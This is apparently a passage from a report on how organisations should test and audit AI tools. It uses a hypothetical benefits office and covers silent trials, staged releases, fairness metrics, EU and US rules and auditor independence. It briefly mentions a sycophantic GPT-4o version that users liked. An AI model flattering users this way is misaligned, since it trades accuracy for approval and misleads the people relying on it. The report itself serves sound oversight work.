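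A silent trial can't show how people will respond, so it would miss alert fatigue, misplaced trust and ignored advice. It also works less well for chatbots, because people can't ask follow-up questions about replies they never see. The office could run the guidance assistant on questions that caseworkers send to a helpdesk, but it could mark only the first replies. A silent version of the *Nature Medicine* trial would have shown only that the models were very good at identifying conditions.

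The best time for a silent trial is before staff depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients, so the researchers could run only the old version in the background while the new one was live.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a small group uses the system first, and the organisation expands access only if the results are good. The results are much more informative if that group is chosen at random. If the benefits office has 40 teams, it could pick ten at random to get the guidance assistant first. Specialists would then check a sample of decisions from all 40 teams without knowing which ones had the assistant. Comparing the ten teams with the other 30 helps the office tell whether a fall in errors came from the assistant or from a quiet month.

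| Failure | Would a silent trial catch it? | Would a staged release catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The site has different cases | Yes | Yes, but some people will already have felt the effects |
| There are too many alerts | It counts them | It shows whether staff start to ignore them |
| Staff accept wrong advice or ignore right advice | No | Yes, if the auditor checks decisions as well as outputs |
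| Alerts change the outcome | It avoids the problem | Yes, with a comparison group |
| The cases change a year later | No | Only if checks continue after the full release |

The office also has to choose the right thing to measure. If it only asks its ten teams whether the assistant is helpful, it could repeat OpenAI's mistake with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which users in the trial had liked.

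A release to a small group can miss rare harms, and a short release can miss changes in how people use the system. Caseworkers may check every answer in the first week because the assistant is new, then stop once it has been right 50 times in a row. The office should compare how often staff catch wrong answers in the first month and the sixth, and keep some teams without the assistant until the sixth month.

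## What should an audit have to show?

Silent trials and staged releases take months, and no office can run them for every piece of software it buys. So people who agree that test scores can mislead still disagree about what evidence an organisation should have to produce. Some want standard metrics, some want users' judgement, and others want measured outcomes or records that show a sound process.

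### Standard metrics and users' judgements

A standard metric lets outsiders check a claim and compare systems. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to turn requirements such as fairness into numerical limits, then keep estimating the risk that a system breaks them. They mention the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four-fifths and so counts as evidence of unfair impact.

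Metrics are easy to calculate once reference answers exist, but someone still has to choose which metrics to use. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group.

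Both claims can be true of the same tool. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 40%, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%. A law that required "a fairness metric" without specifying which would let the developer pick the one its tool passes.

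Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* argues for involving users and domain experts early. Its example is PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is nearby. The glasses' face recognition model had scored above 90% in earlier tests, but on realistic data, in which people didn't always face the camera, the whole system recognised only 10% of them.

The team then chose metrics that reflected what the children needed. One was how long it took a child to hear a person's name after that person appeared, because a child who hears it quickly can say hello first. Watching people use the glasses also showed that two kinds of error, which an overall accuracy score would have treated alike, affected users differently. If the glasses missed someone, the child could usually solve the problem by looking up. But users were very confused when the glasses named people who had already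 left, so the team concentrated on those false alarms.

This approach takes a lot of experts' time, and Microsoft notes that the experts often lack the training for it. It also misses problems that users can't see. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports on a national programme that gave AI scribes to Canadian doctors and nurses. About 90% of the clinicians called the tool valuable, and roughly three-quarters said it saved time. Clinicians can judge well whether a tool makes their day easier, but their ratings don't show how many invented details stayed in patients' notes. The programme's organisers required live demonstrations from suppliers, which Ontario had not required.

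### Trials and records

Bean and colleagues concluded from their *Nature Medicine* trial that developers should test medical chatbots with real users before public release. An outcome test, which measures whether people end up better off, provides the most direct evidence and is usually the most expensive.

Suppose caseworkers get 6% of decisions wrong without the guidance assistant and 4% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, specialists would have to review about 1,900 decisions from each group. At half an hour per decision, those 3,800 reviews would take about 1,900 hours. Specialists would have to review more decisions if some teams are much more careful than others. A trial can also miss rare harms, and the supplier may replace the model before the results are ready.

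Records are the easiest evidence for an outsider to inspect. The tax inspectorate TIGTA argues that without written procedures for checking data, an agency risks inaccurate or biased outputs. Records also let new staff repeat a test after the person who designed it has left. But complete records can describe a bad system, and they may not cover the system people use. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that about 94% of generative AI use in Ontario's public service was on unapproved websites, which an audit of the approved tools would have missed.

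People disagree about which of these kinds of evidence an organisation may leave out, though few reject any of them outright. Current rules are fairly consistent on this. They require records, usually let the organisation choose its own metrics, and rarely require proof that anybody is better off.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's accuracy rules cover high-risk systems. If the benefits office were in the EU, its flagging system would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It is less clear whether the guidance assistant would count, and that would depend on how much it influences decisions.

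Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider (the company that develops the system) must declare the accuracy metrics and results in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds the provider set in advance. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting performance data after release. None of the three articles requires user ratings or a trial.

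So the Act requires a threshold but doesn't set one. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the threshold can't be a purely technical decision, because it determines which errors matter and who bears the risk. They expect the technical standards now being prepared to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. In most cases, providers may also assess their own compliance.

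A single legal threshold would work badly, since the same flagging system had a precision of 17% in one office and 69% in another. But if the provider sets the threshold, it can run private tests first and then "define beforehand" a threshold it already knows its system will meet. The office that buys the system should therefore set its own threshold.

None of these accuracy rules binds anyone yet. A law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026:

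| System | Date when the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use on the relevant date | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, but that article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply until the dates above, so Article 72 appears to have no practical effect before then. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same law, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for the changes. The office could install a flagging system today, never redesign it, and run it until August 2030 before the Act required any evidence of its accuracy.

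### What US rules require

The main federal rules are in M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and complete an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, which is close to requiring evidence of an outcome. But OMB lets agencies support the claimed benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written argument can be enough. The memo also requires monitoring, a route of appeal and user feedback, according to FairNow, a company that helps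 organisations comply with AI rules.

An agency that can't see inside a model may query it and observe the outputs, or send test data to the supplier and get the results back. The second option would let the supplier send back its best attempt, as in Ontario's scribe test. OMB also tells agencies to make sure suppliers don't train their systems on the test data.

An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive requirements that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

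The definition of "high-impact" matters at least as much as the requirements. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office told agencies in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. If a recruiter makes the final choice, the AI's output may not be a "principal basis" for it. But if the recruiter reads only the 20 applications the software ranked highest, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

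NIST, a US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to real use, giving users and affected people a way to report problems, and involving assessors who didn't build the system. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device but sets no general accuracy threshold. Many devices reach the market without a randomised trial because their manufacturers show that they are equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They can also get planned updates approved in advance if they state how they will test each update and what result it must achieve. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices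 in real use, including what should trigger action when performance drops, but the request created no new duties.

| Rules | Metric | Threshold | User feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 72 | Yes, the provider chooses | Yes, the provider chooses | No | No |
| OMB's memo | Metrics or qualitative analysis | No | Yes | Expected benefit, but no trial |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | The organisation decides | Recommended | Recommends checking that the system achieves its purpose |
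| FDA device rules | Depends on the device | Agreed case by case | Manufacturers must handle complaints | Reports of serious harm, sometimes a trial |

### Do agencies follow the rules?

In September 2026 TIGTA reviewed how the IRS documents its AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) quotes the main result: one of five use cases had documents describing how staff tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents. IRS managers said they had done the checks but had not made it a priority to write them down or standardise them.

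This means that nobody outside the team can tell whether the checks were adequate, or repeat them when the data change. It doesn't prove that the data were bad. The managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk.

The IRS also said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using as of November 2026. OMB had required agencies to complete these assessments before putting a system into use, and to document all the minimum practices by April 2026. Its memo told agencies to stop using any non-compliant system that didn't have a waiver. The IRS instead promised to finish the assessments, which suggests that this requirement is weaker in practice than on paper.

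*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found problems with the IRS's list of AI systems itself. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. More than a quarter of the entries didn't state how the use would benefit the agency. An auditor can't test whether those systems work as intended, because nobody has recorded what they were meant to do.

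GAO found that the list left out several AI tools that officials said contractors were providing to help build criminal cases. Another tool, which looks for IRS system users who may be insider threats, wasn't listed until June 2025, more than two and a half years after work on it began. Changes to the rules about what to list caused some of these delays.

The IRS manual requires independent reviews of every high-impact use of AI, but the agency may not have enough people to carry them out. The unit that compiles its AI list told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a plan to fill skill gaps and a process for checking the list.

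### How independent is the auditor?

Suppliers' own figures are useful for deciding what to test, but they are weak grounds for approving a system. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in Michigan's test than in Epic's own, partly because Epic had used a more favourable definition of sepsis. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, and a buyer can guard against it by writing the definitions, keeping the reference answers secret and watching the test.

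An auditor also needs access and the right to publish, and both often depend on the company under audit. Vadlamani and colleagues note that AI companies are sharing less about their data and models to stay ahead of competitors, so outsiders can often test only the outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given METR early access to models, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also limit or withdraw it.

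Public auditors are in a stronger position. For its review of the IRS, GAO read the agency's internal list of AI uses, including 65 that the public list can leave out because they are sensitive or count as research. The IRS could comment on technical points, but GAO decided which comments to accept and published the report.

Public auditors can also follow up on their recommendations. Ontario's Auditor General does so after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. But these auditors can't order changes.

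The *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over certain systems, including those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand access, enter business premises and appoint outside auditors. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses an inspection. The office may still lack enough skilled staff to use these powers.

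None of this tells the benefits office whether its guidance assistant gives the right deadline. For that, the office needs terms in its own contract with the supplier:

- Its auditors can test every new version and read the logs.
- The supplier can correct factual errors in a report but can't block it.
- The auditor's fee doesn't depend on the verdict.
- The office can publish the results, apart from personal data and security details.

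It is much easier to get these terms before signing the contract than after a bad result.

### A combined plan for the benefits office

The plan below is for the guidance assistant. The office writes down the limits before anyone sees a result.

| Stage | Checks | Result that stops the assistant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Specialists mark 400 random helpdesk questions and 100 risky ones | Fewer than 372 of the 400 answers are correct and complete, or any of the 500 would lead staff to refuse a valid claim | Head of policy |
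| Six-month pilot | Ten of the 40 teams, chosen at random, use the assistant. Specialists review 2,000 decisions from those teams and 2,000 from the others. Caseworkers complete the structured form | The pilot teams make clearly more wrong decisions, or an answer causes a wrongful refusal | Head of policy can pause the pilot. The office's director decides whether to expand it |
| After launch | Specialists mark 200 random answers a month and follow up successful appeals. They test again before any change to the model or the guidance | The running results show accuracy below 90%, or an answer causes a wrongful refusal | Any senior policy specialist can pause it. Restarting needs the head of policy and the director |

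The limit is 372 correct answers out of 400, or 93%, because at that score the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just above 90%.

The ban on dangerous answers is so strict that an assistant that gives one in every 1,000 answers still has a 33% chance of giving at least one in the 400 random questions. A stop should therefore mean finding the cause, fixing it and testing a fresh sample, rather than cancelling the project. The office also has to keep its ordinary guidance search working, because it can realistically pause the assistant only if caseworkers have something else to use.

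Caseworkers don't notice every wrong answer, so their good ratings can't clear the assistant. But one credible report from a caseworker of a dangerous answer is enough to pause it while a specialist checks. A specialist can also pause the assistant without asking anyone, but restarting it takes two signatures. Neither the supplier nor the manager who promised the savings has a vote.

The pilot takes most of the time, because reviewing its 4,000 decisions takes 2,000 hours. Marking 500 answers at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, and the monthly checks take about 200 hours a year. The pilot is worth the time here. If the assistant reduces wrong decisions from 6% to 4% of 10,000 claims a month, it prevents 2,400 wrong decisions in a year, so the review takes less than an hour for each one prevented. If it makes decisions worse, only a quarter of the teams will have used it. If the result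 is unclear, the office should extend the pilot.

For the flagging system, the office would start with a silent trial instead of a set of questions, and would set separate limits for needless flags and missed claims.

### When mistakes are cheap

Suppose the office buys a tool that reads incoming letters and sends each one to the right team. The office gets 2,000 letters a day, and sorting them by hand takes 20 seconds each, or about 11 hours a day. If the tool sends 5% of them to the wrong team and each of those takes two minutes to redirect, correcting its mistakes takes a little over three hours a day.

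A 2,000-hour review would take as much time as 600 days of those mistakes, so the office shouldn't do one. It can instead check 100 letters, give the tool to every team and count the letters that come back. Sorting by hand becomes quicker once the tool gets more than about one letter in six wrong, so the mailroom manager can watch the returns and switch the tool off if errors pass that level.

User feedback is also much better evidence about this tool than about the assistant, because a team that handles housing costs will notice at once that a letter is about childcare, but a new recruit may never notice that a deadline is wrong.

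The exception is an appeal that arrives just before its deadline. If it sits with the wrong team for a week, the claimant may lose the right to be heard, which staff can't quickly reverse. The office should have a person sort any letter that might be an appeal, and check a random sample of the rest for appeals the tool missed.
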